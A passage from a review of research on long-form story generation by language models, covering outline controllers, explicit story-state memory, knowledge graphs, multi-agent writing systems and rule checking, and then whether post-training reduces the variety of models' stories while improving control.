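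A small second network, the controller, steers the writing. Given an outline item *d* and the beginning of a passage, it estimates the probability *M* that the passage matches *d*. The program then gives each candidate next word *w* a weight proportional to

P(*w* | text) × *M*(text + *w*, *d*)^λ,

where λ sets the strength of control. This has the same form as the correct rule for steering towards an ending, but DOC estimates the second factor only for the current outline item, so it relies on the outline to lead to the ending.

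To train the controller, Yang and colleagues paired story passages with summaries. Some of the passages matched their summary at first and then switched to text from elsewhere in the same story, which taught the controller to detect when a passage departs from its summary. During generation, the control strength λ starts at zero for each outline item and rises in steps until the text has covered the item. If λ is too high, the text becomes narrow and repetitive.

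Annotators compared passages from 20 DOC stories, averaging about 3,500 words, with passages that Re3 wrote for the same main events. They judged 67.6 per cent of DOC's passages coherent and 65.3 per cent relevant to the outline, against 45.1 and 37.1 per cent of Re3's. Another test measured whether authors got what they asked for more directly than most experiments on long stories do. People wrote a premise, spent up to 15 minutes editing the plan, and then chose which system's passage better followed their intentions. They chose DOC 80 per cent of the time and Re3 17 per cent.

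Removing either the detailed outline or the controller made passages follow the main outline significantly less well, while the effects on coherence were too small to be conclusive. An annotator also checked whether each of the smallest planned events took place in the text, and found that 58.5 per cent did with the controller and 37.8 per cent without it. Some of the omissions were partly due to the plan, because the missing events were vague or didn't fit their surroundings. The model that wrote the stories could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a current model would probably skip far fewer events.

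### What an outline leaves out

An outline written before chapter one can't include details the model adds in chapter two. Suppose the outline says only that the doctor visits the colonel. While writing the scene, the model gives the doctor a limp and a sister in Leeds. If it then writes chapter ten from the outline alone, it may contradict these details by having the doctor run upstairs or describing the doctor as an only child. Yang and colleagues found inconsistent names and genders in DOC's stories despite their detailed planning.

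A rolling summary is the simplest way to carry such details forward. After each chapter, the model rewrites its summary of the story so far, then writes the next chapter from the outline and the new summary. The model can lose or alter details each time it rewrites the summary.

Wan and Chen traced two such losses. In a fantasy story, a magic stone "sang" when the hero met a companion in chapter two, and again in chapter three. By chapter eight, the summary described the singing as humming and pulsing and included the claim that the stone had never sung for him. The model then wrote in chapter eight that the stone was singing for the first time since a much earlier event. The summary was 2,644 words long by then, so the cause was repeated paraphrase rather than lack of space. In a 100,000-word novel whose plot depended on people's birth dates, a character said she was born in 1961, but the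 summary later put her birth at about 1963, and chapter 38 gave the date as 6 February 1963.

### A state the writer edits

Wan and Chen designed NSTAGENT to avoid rewriting everything after each chapter. It works as follows:

1. A planner writes a premise and expands it into a list of chapters, each with a title, a description and a target length. A 100,000-word novel has 40 chapters. The program then freezes this outline.
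2. For each chapter, the model receives the original request, the whole outline and the current story state, but none of the earlier chapters.
3. It can open earlier chapters up to three times and run up to five searches, each of which returns the eight best-matching excerpts.
4. It writes the chapter. The program rejects any draft more than 20 per cent longer or shorter than its target.
5. It can replace up to three passages, in this chapter or earlier ones, to fix errors.
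6. It submits one update to the story state.

The state has three parts. *C* holds a snapshot of each character, including location, goal, relationships, knowledge and possessions. *P* lists past events that may matter later and that the outline doesn't already mention. *F* lists future requirements, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question. After chapter *t*, the program applies these rules:

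- *Cₜ* is *Cₜ₋₁* with a new snapshot in place of the old one for each character who has changed;
- *Pₜ* = *Pₜ₋₁* ∪ {new events};
- *Fₜ* = (*Fₜ₋₁* ∪ {new requirements}) \ {fulfilled requirements}.

Suppose that after chapter eight of the mystery, *F* contains "explain the stopped clock" and "find the missing key". In chapter nine, the detective finds the key in the doctor's coat, and the colonel's widow receives an anonymous letter. The update gives the detective a new snapshot that includes what she now knows. It adds the discovery to *P*, removes "find the missing key" from *F* and adds "reveal who wrote the letter" to *F*. It keeps every other entry word for word.

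*F* resembles a narrative planner's list of unmet conditions. A planner returns a story only when its list is empty, but NSTAGENT stops after the last planned chapter even if *F* still contains requirements. Its 100,000-word novels ended with about nine open requirements on average, though the model may have fulfilled some of these without removing them from *F*.

The system also repeats the user's request in the context window for every chapter and leaves out the model's earlier prose unless the model looks it up. If dilution and self-conditioning cause drift, this should limit both. A rolling summary has the same advantage, so comparing the two mainly tests the effects of the memory's form and of being able to look things up.

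Wan and Chen had both methods write from identical outlines, for 100 requests at most lengths and 50 at the longest. The table gives the contradictions their judge detected per 10,000 words, counted in a window of fixed size at the end of each story:

| Target length (words) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAGENT | GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAGENT |
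|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With Luna, the two methods made about the same number of errors at 10,000 words, presumably because a strong model can fit most of what matters in a short story into a summary. Their error counts diverged once stories reached 20,000 words. At 100,000 words, the 95 per cent confidence interval for NSTAGENT's advantage is about 0.9 to 3.5 errors with Luna and 2.9 to 6.4 with DeepSeek.

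The largest gains were in facts that a snapshot can store exactly. In DeepSeek's longest novels, name confusions fell from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words, and contradictions in what characters remember fell from 2.09 to 1.05. The gains were smaller for abandoned plot elements, which the list of future requirements should prevent. These fell from 1.18 to 0.85 with DeepSeek but only from 1.94 to 1.90 with Luna.

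The experiment also doesn't show whether an explicit state helps a story reach its requested ending. Both methods used the same frozen outline, which included the ending, and nobody checked separately whether the last chapter contained it. At 100,000 words, NSTAGENT had a slightly higher average score for writing quality, which partly reflects how well a story fits the request (9.2 against 9.0 with DeepSeek, and 9.2 against 9.1 with Luna).

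Wan and Chen removed parts of the system one at a time and had DeepSeek write 20,000-word stories with each version. The full system had 8.4 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 9.4 without the story state and 9.8 without the tools for reading, searching and correcting. Both reduced versions still had fewer errors than the rolling summary, which had 10.9. Without the state, the model looked up earlier text 53 times per story instead of 31, and abandoned plot elements rose from 0.53 to 0.84.

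Wan and Chen attribute the benefit mainly to the state, noting that Luna improves even though it hardly ever searches. For DeepSeek, the ablation suggests that being able to reread the book helped at least as much as keeping notes on it.

Generating a 100,000-word novel with DeepSeek cost $1.32 using NSTAGENT and $1.39 using a rolling summary. NSTAGENT's explicit state requires far more input, but the provider charges about a thirtieth of the normal price for input it has recently processed. Without that discount, the NSTAGENT novel would cost $2.28. The state's list of past events also keeps growing, and in one case the final state was 18,500 words long, a sixth of the length of the novel.

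An explicit record can preserve mistakes as well as facts. In a horror story by Luna, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter. In chapter four, the model calls him Bishop Haldane and records that name in the state, and the later chapters that name him use it. The program never compares a new entry with the earlier text, and the models used the correction tool at most 2.3 times per story on average. The version with a rolling summary happened to keep the bishop's name right.

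All these scores come from a model judge in the same family as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. No human readers took part, so it isn't known whether readers would notice the difference.

### Graphs of facts

A knowledge graph stores a story as short statements about people and things. Wang and colleagues' system, DOME, uses four-part statements such as (doctor, hides, key, 9), where 9 is the chapter number. Before writing a passage, DOME retrieves statements about the people and things involved, and a language model filters out the irrelevant ones.

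DOME also postpones part of its planning. It starts with a rough five-stage outline, from exposition to resolution, but plans the details of each stage only after writing the previous one. Details invented in the second stage can therefore shape the plan for the third, while the rough outline still determines the overall plot.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, 0.56 per cent of the statements in DOME's stories conflicted with other statements, compared with 4.52 per cent when they removed the graph. However, the version without the graph had access to only two rounds of its earlier conversation, so it also lacked most of the story. Readers ranked DOME above DOC and Re3 on every measure, including relevance to the premise.

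Tests by other researchers were less favourable. Wan and Chen found 16.8 errors per 10,000 words in DOME's stories with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against 9.3 when the same model wrote a story in one go, though DOME wrote stories for only 20 of the 100 requests. In the *ConWriter* experiments, Li and colleagues compared DOME with direct writing in nine combinations of model and length, and DOME had fewer errors in five and more in four. Reports of how many times DOME calls the model per story range from about 16 to 3,500, so these groups may not have tested exactly the same program.

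*Storyteller* (2025) describes a program that uses a graph earlier, while planning the plot. The program proposes the next event as a subject, a verb and an object. It retrieves recent events involving the same subject or object, and a model then accepts the proposal or rewrites it to fit them. The program writes prose only after the chapter's events are complete. GPT-4o judged the stories against ones it had written itself, which were set at a score of 50. *Storyteller*'s stories scored 77.6 for relevance to the request, and 67.3 without the graph. This suggests that a record of past events can help a story stay on its subject as well as avoid contradictions, although GPT-4o also wrote the stories it was judging.

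### Dividing the work among agents

Some systems divide planning, writing and checking among agents, which are separate model calls with different instructions. *StoryWriter* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses one agent to propose events, each with a time, place and characters, and another to check that they make sense. Other agents break the events into smaller ones and spread these across chapters, not always in chronological order. A coordinator then compresses the story so far, keeping what matters for the current event, and rewrites any new passage that departs from the plan.

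The ablations separate adherence to the premise from other qualities unusually well. GPT-4o scored the stories' relevance at 4.1 out of 5. The score fell to 3.7 when the coordinator no longer rewrote passages, and to 2.2 when a few generic sentences replaced the detailed event outline. Arranging events in chronological order left relevance almost unchanged at 4.0 but reduced complexity from 4.6 to 3.8. In this system, then, stories kept to their premise mostly because of the plan, with some help from checking the text against it.

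The same division of labour doesn't reliably prevent contradictions. Wan and Chen found 11.8 errors per 10,000 words in the 10,000-word stories StoryWriter produced with DeepSeek, more than with direct writing. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods had similar error rates, at 7.7 and 8.0.

MAGNET, described in *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026), revives TALE-SPIN's idea of letting characters act for themselves by giving each character its own agent. At every step, the agents propose actions that fit their characters' personalities and the story's current goal. A critic sends back actions that are vague, repetitive or out of character, and a narrator chooses among the rest and writes a paragraph. Only the actions the narrator chooses change the shared state.

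Ho and colleagues had two language models act as editors and comment on five stories at each of two lengths. At 100 pages, MAGNET's stories received an average of 86 critical comments, compared with 106 for StoryWriter's and 201 for those Claude Opus 4.7 wrote without such a system. The researchers checked a sample of these comments and agreed with more than 80 per cent. The editors' overall scores differed less, with 79.6 out of 100 for MAGNET, 74.1 for StoryWriter and 71.0 for Claude Opus 4.7.

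These results don't show that MAGNET keeps to a goal. It replaces any goal that the characters haven't achieved within 15 steps, because their actions become repetitive, and every 40 steps it moves the story to a new kind of conflict. Under Cohen and Levesque's conditions, slow progress is not a reason to give up a goal. MAGNET's design is better suited to keeping a story lively than to reaching a fixed ending. If a user wants the doctor unmasked on the final page, MAGNET may make that ending less likely even as it improves style and coherence.

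### Checking each scene against rules

ConWriter comes closest to a symbolic planner. Before each scene, it derives conditions that must already hold, changes that the scene must bring about, and changes that it must not make. In the mystery, a scene might require the detective to have found the key, require her to confront the doctor, and forbid anyone to give the doctor an alibi. The program counts violations in the draft,

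*V* = *V*_before + *V*_after + *V*_forbidden + *V*_other,

where the last term covers contradictions in matters such as dates, characters and style. It accepts the scene only if *V* is zero. Otherwise, it rewrites the offending sentences and checks again. If repeated attempts fail, it leaves the scene out and doesn't update its record of the story.

A planner can prove that a plan works because its actions have exact effects. ConWriter has to interpret prose to decide whether a condition holds, and it can enforce only the conditions it has recorded. Still, the required changes let it check whether a scene has its intended effect on the plot, which a summary alone doesn't allow.

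Li and colleagues tested it on 20 stories at each length. In 12,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, errors fell from 0.66 to 0.33 per 10,000 words, or from about 16 detected errors to about eight across all 20 stories. With GPT-5.4-nano, the density fell by 59 per cent, but that was a drop from two errors to one. These densities aren't comparable with Wan and Chen's. They also cover only contradictions, and don't measure how often the rules kept a plot on course.

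In a sample of five cases, ConWriter's checking raised DeepSeek's token use from 63,000 to about 496,000 per story. GPT-5 did not reliably finish stories with target lengths of 6,000 and 12,000 words, because repeated demands for repairs either failed to fix the errors or caused it to miss the required length. Enforcing many local conditions can therefore make a model worse at following a global one, such as length.

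### Training models to write longer stories

All these systems leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train a model to write long texts in one go. The LongWriter models learned to do this from long examples, and LongWriter-Zero learned through reinforcement learning.

Xia and colleagues used StoryWriter to produce about 5,500 stories, averaging 8,000 words, and trained two small models on them to write such stories directly from a premise. On their length scale, a story half as long as requested gets 50 points out of 100, and one a third as long gets none. For stories of 4,000 to 10,000 words, training raised the small model GLM4-9B's scores from 0 to 88.7 for length and from 2.0 to 3.5 out of 5 for quality. GPT-4o, without this training, scored only 15.3 for length but 3.7 for quality. The training thus taught a small model to write longer and better stories, but they were no better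 than the shorter ones from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The quality score averages relevance with five other measures, so it doesn't show whether the trained model kept closer to the premise.

Reinforcement learning can instead reward the work that a writing system does between chapters. Wan and Chen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to use NSTAGENT. A chapter of acceptable length earned the reward

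*R* = ½ × (*C* + *Q*)/2 + ½ × *S*,

where *C* scores its consistency with earlier chapters, *Q* its writing and *S* the accuracy of the update to the state, all from 0 to 1. A chapter of the wrong length earned nothing. After 48 training steps, errors in 10,000-word stories fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words. The result comes from a single training run and 20 requests, and Wan and Chen used the same requests to compare versions of the model.

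*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to plan chapters rather than write them. The model receives material about a real book up to a certain chapter and writes a plan for the next one. According to *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), this material includes a sketch of the whole story, a summary of earlier chapters, notes on the characters and a brief synopsis of the next chapter. A second model then computes how probable the book's actual next chapter is, given the plan. The more the plan raises that probability, the greater the first model's reward.

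This reward uses a human author's choice as the standard, so no judge has to decide what makes a good story. It covers one chapter at a time, but the author presumably wrote that chapter with later ones in mind, so a model that learns to predict where she planted a clue may learn something about preparing an ending. However, the reward penalises a good plan that differs from hers. The model also gets part of the story's direction from the synopsis, which somebody has to supply if the book hasn't been written yet.

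## Whether instruction tuning trades variety for control

Rewarding a model for matching one novelist's next chapter discourages other good chapters, and ordinary post-training may also discourage good alternatives, on a larger scale. If a hundred people ask an assistant for a mystery in which the doctor is the murderer, every story may follow that instruction, but most may also be set in a country house and involve poisoned sherry. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers even though many would be acceptable.

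Variety can mean three things:

- Variety across answers is how much a model's stories differ when it responds to the same prompt many times.
- Variety across prompts is how much its stories differ when the prompts differ.
- Variety within a story is how much the subject, mood and style change between the first page and the last.

Control is how reliably a model does what the prompt asks. Goal adherence is control over a long output.

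Even if post-training improves control and reduces variety, the two effects may be independent. The common argument that models must lose variety to gain control therefore needs separate evidence.

### Gains in control

Base models are hard to direct. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) gave base models story premises from a Reddit forum, and the models often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. To get stories reliably, the researchers had to supply the first 20 tokens of a human-written story.

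Later stages of post-training add further control. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared instruction tuning alone with instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network trained on human preferences supplies the reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the RLHF model's answers. The RLHF model also did much better on an unfamiliar kind of request, with several steps that built on one another.

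### Losses of variety

Kirk and colleagues also made an early careful measurement of variety. They trained a model with seven billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then had it write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. If *D* is a measure of how much a set of texts differ, and *Oᵢ* is the set of answers to prompt *i*, then

variety across answers = (1/*N*) Σ *D*(*Oᵢ*).

For variety across prompts, they took one answer to each prompt and applied *D* to that collection.

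Compared with instruction tuning, RLHF made the summaries of a single post much more alike in both wording and meaning, but it reduced variety across prompts only a little. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instruction following also showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short texts. The experiment doesn't show how much variety instruction tuning itself had removed, because it used instruction tuning as the baseline.

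The evidence from stories is clearer. Peeperkorn and colleagues chose 53 premises that had each attracted at least 50 human stories, and had five models write 50 stories for each, up to 500 tokens long. In every case, the post-trained version wrote less varied stories than its base model. In two families of OLMo models, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training, variety fell most during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward network.

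Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a newer family, Olmo 3, along three training routes from the same base model. The Think route teaches the model to reason before answering, and the Instruct route teaches it to answer directly. Both use instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table gives the average change in variety of meaning over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

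| Route | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | one stage only | 93 |

The same method removes different amounts of variety depending on the training that came before it. The example answers used to train Think came from only two other models, and most of the loss occurred when Think learned to reproduce them. Instruct's training started from the instruction-tuned Think model and used examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of the restored variety.

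For fiction, Karouzos and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different answers a set contains. The score is exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*), where each *λᵢ* is an eigenvalue of the matrix of similarities between answers, divided by the number of answers. Sixteen identical stories score 1, and 16 with nothing in common score 16. Four groups of four stories score 4 if the stories are identical within each group and wholly different between groups.

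The base model's stories scored 6.9 for variety, while those of the finished Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6. Yet a model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero models' stories were about as varied as the base model's and won only half their comparisons, but nothing in those models' training rewarded good fiction.

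Variety within a story also falls. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human stories 40, 60, 80 or 90 per cent of the way through and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a website where anyone can publish. The researchers then compared the continuations with the rest of each original story.

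To measure how evenly a story moves between subjects, they converted each sentence to an embedding and took the distance from each sentence to the next. The measure of unevenness is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean. It is zero if every step is the same size, and higher if the story stays on one subject for a while and then jumps to another. A second program labelled the main emotion in each sentence, and a third placed the stories by style. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

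| Measure | Human authors | Base model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of movement between subjects | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict (%) | 20 | 47 | 7.5 |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity (%) | 21 | 33 | 13 |
| Neutral sentences (%) | 29 | 13 | 45 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

The trained model's average step from one subject to the next was slightly longer than a human author's, but its steps were more alike. Most of this narrowing was complete after DPO, and the last stage of reinforcement learning changed little. Part of the difference between the base model and the first trained version may come from the prompts, because only the trained versions received an instruction to continue the story.

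The three kinds of fiction also became hard to tell apart in the trained model's continuations. The share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between the human collections, but by only 3.3 between the continuations. Differences in style nearly disappeared. This is a loss of variety across prompts, and it looks like a loss of control too, because someone who gives a model the first half of a literary story presumably wants the second half to match.

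### How a reward narrows the range

Suppose a base model gives answer *y* the probability *b*(*y*), and training changes this to π(*y*). In standard reward training, the developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/*b*(*y*)].

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if training changes nothing. The starting model has often already been instruction-tuned, but the reasoning is the same.

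At the best possible setting, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The benefit of a little more probability on *y* is *r*(*y*) − β ln[π(*y*)/*b*(*y*)] − β, so this quantity must be equal for all answers. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) ∝ *b*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Two plots for the doctor mystery, one with poison and one with a fall from a cliff, both meet the user's only requirement, that the doctor be guilty. If the base model gives them equal probability but the poison plot's reward is higher by 1, the trained model favours the poison plot by exp(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the cliff plot still appears about a quarter of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and the cliff plot almost never appears.

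Real training doesn't reach the optimum the formula describes, because a model learns only from the answers it happens to sample and developers stop training long before that point. Under the formula, a larger β should keep the model closer to its starting point and so preserve more of its variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased β, variety across answers fell. The reinforcement learning in the Olmo 3 study had no penalty for moving away from the starting point. The formula would then put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, yet that stage slightly increased variety on the Think route.

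Small differences in reward can also come from the people who rate the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar text. They model the reward as

*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α ln *b*(*y*),

where *r*_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the preference for text that the base model finds probable. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

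π(*y*) ∝ *b*(*y*)^γ exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the options that the base model already makes more likely gain probability even when the alternatives are equally good. Suppose the base model's odds of poison over the cliff are 2 to 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6, and the odds become 2⁶ to 1, or 64 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters tended to find the more probable one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another. These figures use the average log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for a whole story. Equally correct answers can also differ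 in merit, since predictable prose may simply be clearer. But in fiction, where many plots are about equally good, even a slight preference of this kind could determine which one a model writes.

### Whether control requires the loss

Some loss of variety is unavoidable. If a base model makes the doctor guilty in one mystery out of ten, a model asked for a guilty doctor must stop writing the other nine. But its stories about guilty doctors can still differ from one another as much as the base model's do.

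Suppose the reward formula gives every story with a guilty doctor a reward of 1 and every other story 0. With β = 0.1, the share of stories with a guilty doctor rises from 10 per cent to 99.96 per cent. Any two stories that satisfy the request have equal rewards, so their relative odds stay the same as in the base model. In principle, then, tuning can give almost perfect control without reducing the variety among stories that satisfy the request.

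Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, came close to showing this in practice. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small, already post-trained model, to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and to answer in a strict, machine-readable format. The model chose the name Astrid more than ten per cent of the time. They then trained it further in two ways. Ordinary DPO used pairs in which a correctly formatted answer was preferred to a wrongly formatted one. Their own method, DivPO, also used pairs in which both answers were correctly formatted and the rarer one was preferred.

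| Model | Answers in the right format (%) | Different values among valid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 45.5 | 24.1 |
| After DPO | 99.99 | 8.5 |
| After DivPO | 99.8 | 54.1 |

The last column divides the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid answers, then averages the three results. Both methods taught the model to follow the format almost perfectly. DPO cut variety by nearly two-thirds while the other method more than doubled it, so better control didn't require a loss of variety. The DPO result also shows that real training can narrow a model's choices even when the reward treats all valid answers alike. However, a three-part description is far simpler than a story, and a novelist's instructions are harder to check than a file format.

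The Olmo 3 results support the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among only the correct answers on six tasks that a program could mark, to see how much of the narrowing came from models giving fewer wrong answers. On a test of instruction following, 83 per cent of the loss of variety remained when they counted only answers that obeyed the instructions, compared with less than ten per cent for correct answers on one programming test. Most of the variety lost on the instruction-following test was therefore allowed by the instructions. However, the RL-Zero models, which had barely narrowed, satisfied only about 49 per cent of these instructions, compared with 79 per cent for the Think model, so no model in this family combined the best control with the most variety.

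Instruction tuning doesn't always narrow a model either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*(*y*), this chance is

*C* = Σ *p*(*y*)².

With ten equally likely answers, *C* is 1/10. The ratio *R* is a model's *C* divided by the *C* of the people it should resemble. If *R* is 2, the model has half as many effective choices as people do. If *R* is below 1, its answers vary too much.

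Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with a typical *R* between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 after enough training. In a second experiment, which used solutions to programming problems and similarity instead of exact matches, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides. They also proved that the gap between the two values of *C* is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that has learned its examples well must have about the right amount of variety.

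This result makes the choice of training examples more important, because a model that faithfully learns from two other models will produce about as little variety as they do. The theorem covers training by imitation, not training with rewards, and nobody in this study trained a model on fiction.

Post-training can reduce control. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over the wishes of the group. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable answers. As training went on, the models came to choose the favoured side almost every time when the prompt was neutral, as intended, but they became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. This happened with instruction tuning, DPO and RLHF, and also on topics left out of training.

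In most cases where the models failed to follow the instruction, they also failed a separate question about which answer expressed the requested view, so their trained preference does not fully explain the failures. After brief training on such recognition questions, a Llama model that had lost nearly all ability to switch sides could do so on more than 90 per cent of new questions, while largely keeping its trained preference. The recognition questions closely resembled the instructions, which may explain part of the recovery.

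Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, so its effects are probably stronger than those of the mixed training that commercial models receive. If the same thing happens with fiction, a model rewarded thousands of times for hopeful endings might have difficulty writing a bleak one on request. The training would then reduce both the variety of the model's stories and the user's control over them, instead of trading one for the other.

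Instruction-tuned models can also lack variety when the prompt asks for it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts that called for an even choice between options. As the title indicates, the models could state the right probabilities, but they gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. For some prompts, the leading option's score exceeded its rival's by over 14, which means odds of more than a million to one.

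These experiments are strong evidence that models can gain control without losing variety. When variety does drop, it seems to be because developers usually reward control without also protecting variety.

### Whether the lost variety was worth having

Much of the variety lost in post-training may have been bad writing. Base models wander off the subject, break into forum comments and repeat themselves, all of which raises a variety score. The 97 per cent preference for the post-trained Olmo models' stories supports this view, although the judge was another post-trained model and may share their bias towards typical writing. The base model's style also varied six times as much as that of the *New Yorker* authors, so matching human fiction would have required removing most of that variation.

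Li and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the trained model, by being too restrained, ends further from human writing in its emotions than the base model was. They make this claim in rejecting the idea that post-training does what a good editor does. The base model's share of conflict sentences was 27 percentage points above the human share, and the trained model's was 12.5 points below it. The gap from human writing fell from 12 points to eight for surprise and curiosity, and stayed at about 16 for neutral sentences.

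Their checks on other model families also support the defence of instruction tuning. In the *New Yorker* stories, human authors expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity in 41 per cent of sentences. Post-training lowered the share from 67.6 to 38.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.4 to 35.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 55.1 to 32.8 for Gemma-3-12B. In emotion, at least, these trained models resemble the human authors more than their base models do.

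But the results for style count against the defence. The trained OLMo model's stories varied in style about half as much as human ones, so training removed much more than the excess. Peeperkorn and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models' stories with human ones. More of the trained models' stories fell within the range of human stories, which suggests better quality. But fewer of the human stories fell within the models' range, so the models had stopped writing some kinds of story that people write.

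No one has measured how much of the lost variety in fiction was bad writing. The Olmo 3 study separated correct answers from incorrect ones, which works only where a program can mark them. A comparable test for stories would measure variety after readers had discarded the poor ones from both models. Li and colleagues used no readers, so it's also unclear whether people notice or mind the flatter rhythm.

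### Restoring variety

The simplest remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a greater chance of being chosen. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this on their character descriptions and found that quality fell sharply. Temperature affects every choice of token, including those where only one token makes sense.

DivPO changes the training instead. For each prompt, the program samples many answers, scores them with a reward network, and forms one group near the top score and another near the bottom. Training then encourages the rarest answer in the top group and discourages the most common answer in the bottom group. A threshold ρ sets how wide the groups are, so a larger ρ gives more weight to variety and less to quality.

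On lists of five keywords for a story with a given title, DivPO achieved its headline gain of 74.6 per cent in variety over DPO, with quality 6.4 per cent lower. The gain was much smaller in one-paragraph stories written from these lists. Sets of 16 stories contained about 814 different words with DivPO at ρ = 30 per cent, 15 per cent more than the 708 with DPO, and the quality score was 0.160, compared with 0.164 for DPO. The original Llama model wrote all the paragraphs, and the trained models supplied only the keywords. Counting different words also doesn't measure whether the plots differed.

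Peeperkorn and colleagues combine the instruction-tuned model with its base model during writing, without changing either. Their method, conformative decoding, first keeps only the next tokens to which the tuned model gives a reasonably high probability. It then averages the logarithms of the two models' probabilities for those tokens. If the tuned model makes "poison" four times as likely as "cliff" and the base model makes them equally likely, the combined odds are 2 to 1. Because the tuned model selects the candidates, the base model can't introduce nonsense.

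Averaging in a base model's predictions produced modest but statistically significant gains in variety in four of the five models, with no loss of quality. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, had lost the least variety to begin with, and on one measure the method made its stories less varied. The method also requires running two models at once with access to their internal probabilities, which rules out most commercial assistants. In a long story, it could also weaken the author's goal, because the base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions and its predictions would influence thousands of choices. The experiments stopped at 500 tokens and didn't check for this.

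A user of a commercial assistant can try to get more variety by changing the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for five answers together with their probabilities, instead of asking for one answer five times. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give the most typical joke, whereas its typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing, this method raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompts and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. More capable models benefited more. Much of the variety had evidently survived post-training, and the models' ability to follow an unusual instruction brought it back.

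Dierking and colleagues suggest that developers decide in advance how often each kind of answer should appear. They add to the reward formula a second penalty that grows as the model's mix of answers departs from the chosen mix. In theory, the best solution changes only how often each kind appears and leaves the relative odds of answers within each kind unchanged. In fiction, for example, a developer might require a third of tragedies to end in reconciliation when the request gives no further detail, though someone would have to defend that number. So far the method has had only a preliminary test on questions of values.

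None of these experiments measured whether more varied stories still reached their requested endings. For long work, it seems safest to seek variety in the plan, where it does little harm. An author can ask for five different outlines, choose one and have the model follow it closely. The keyword experiment worked roughly this way, since all the added variety came from the five words that preceded each paragraph.

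### Inside one long story

Variety and control might conflict more directly within a single novel. In the stories written for ConStory-Bench, contradictions tended to occur where the model's next-token predictions were less certain. If that uncertainty causes contradictions, the sharper probabilities that post-training produces would make a story more consistent but less varied.

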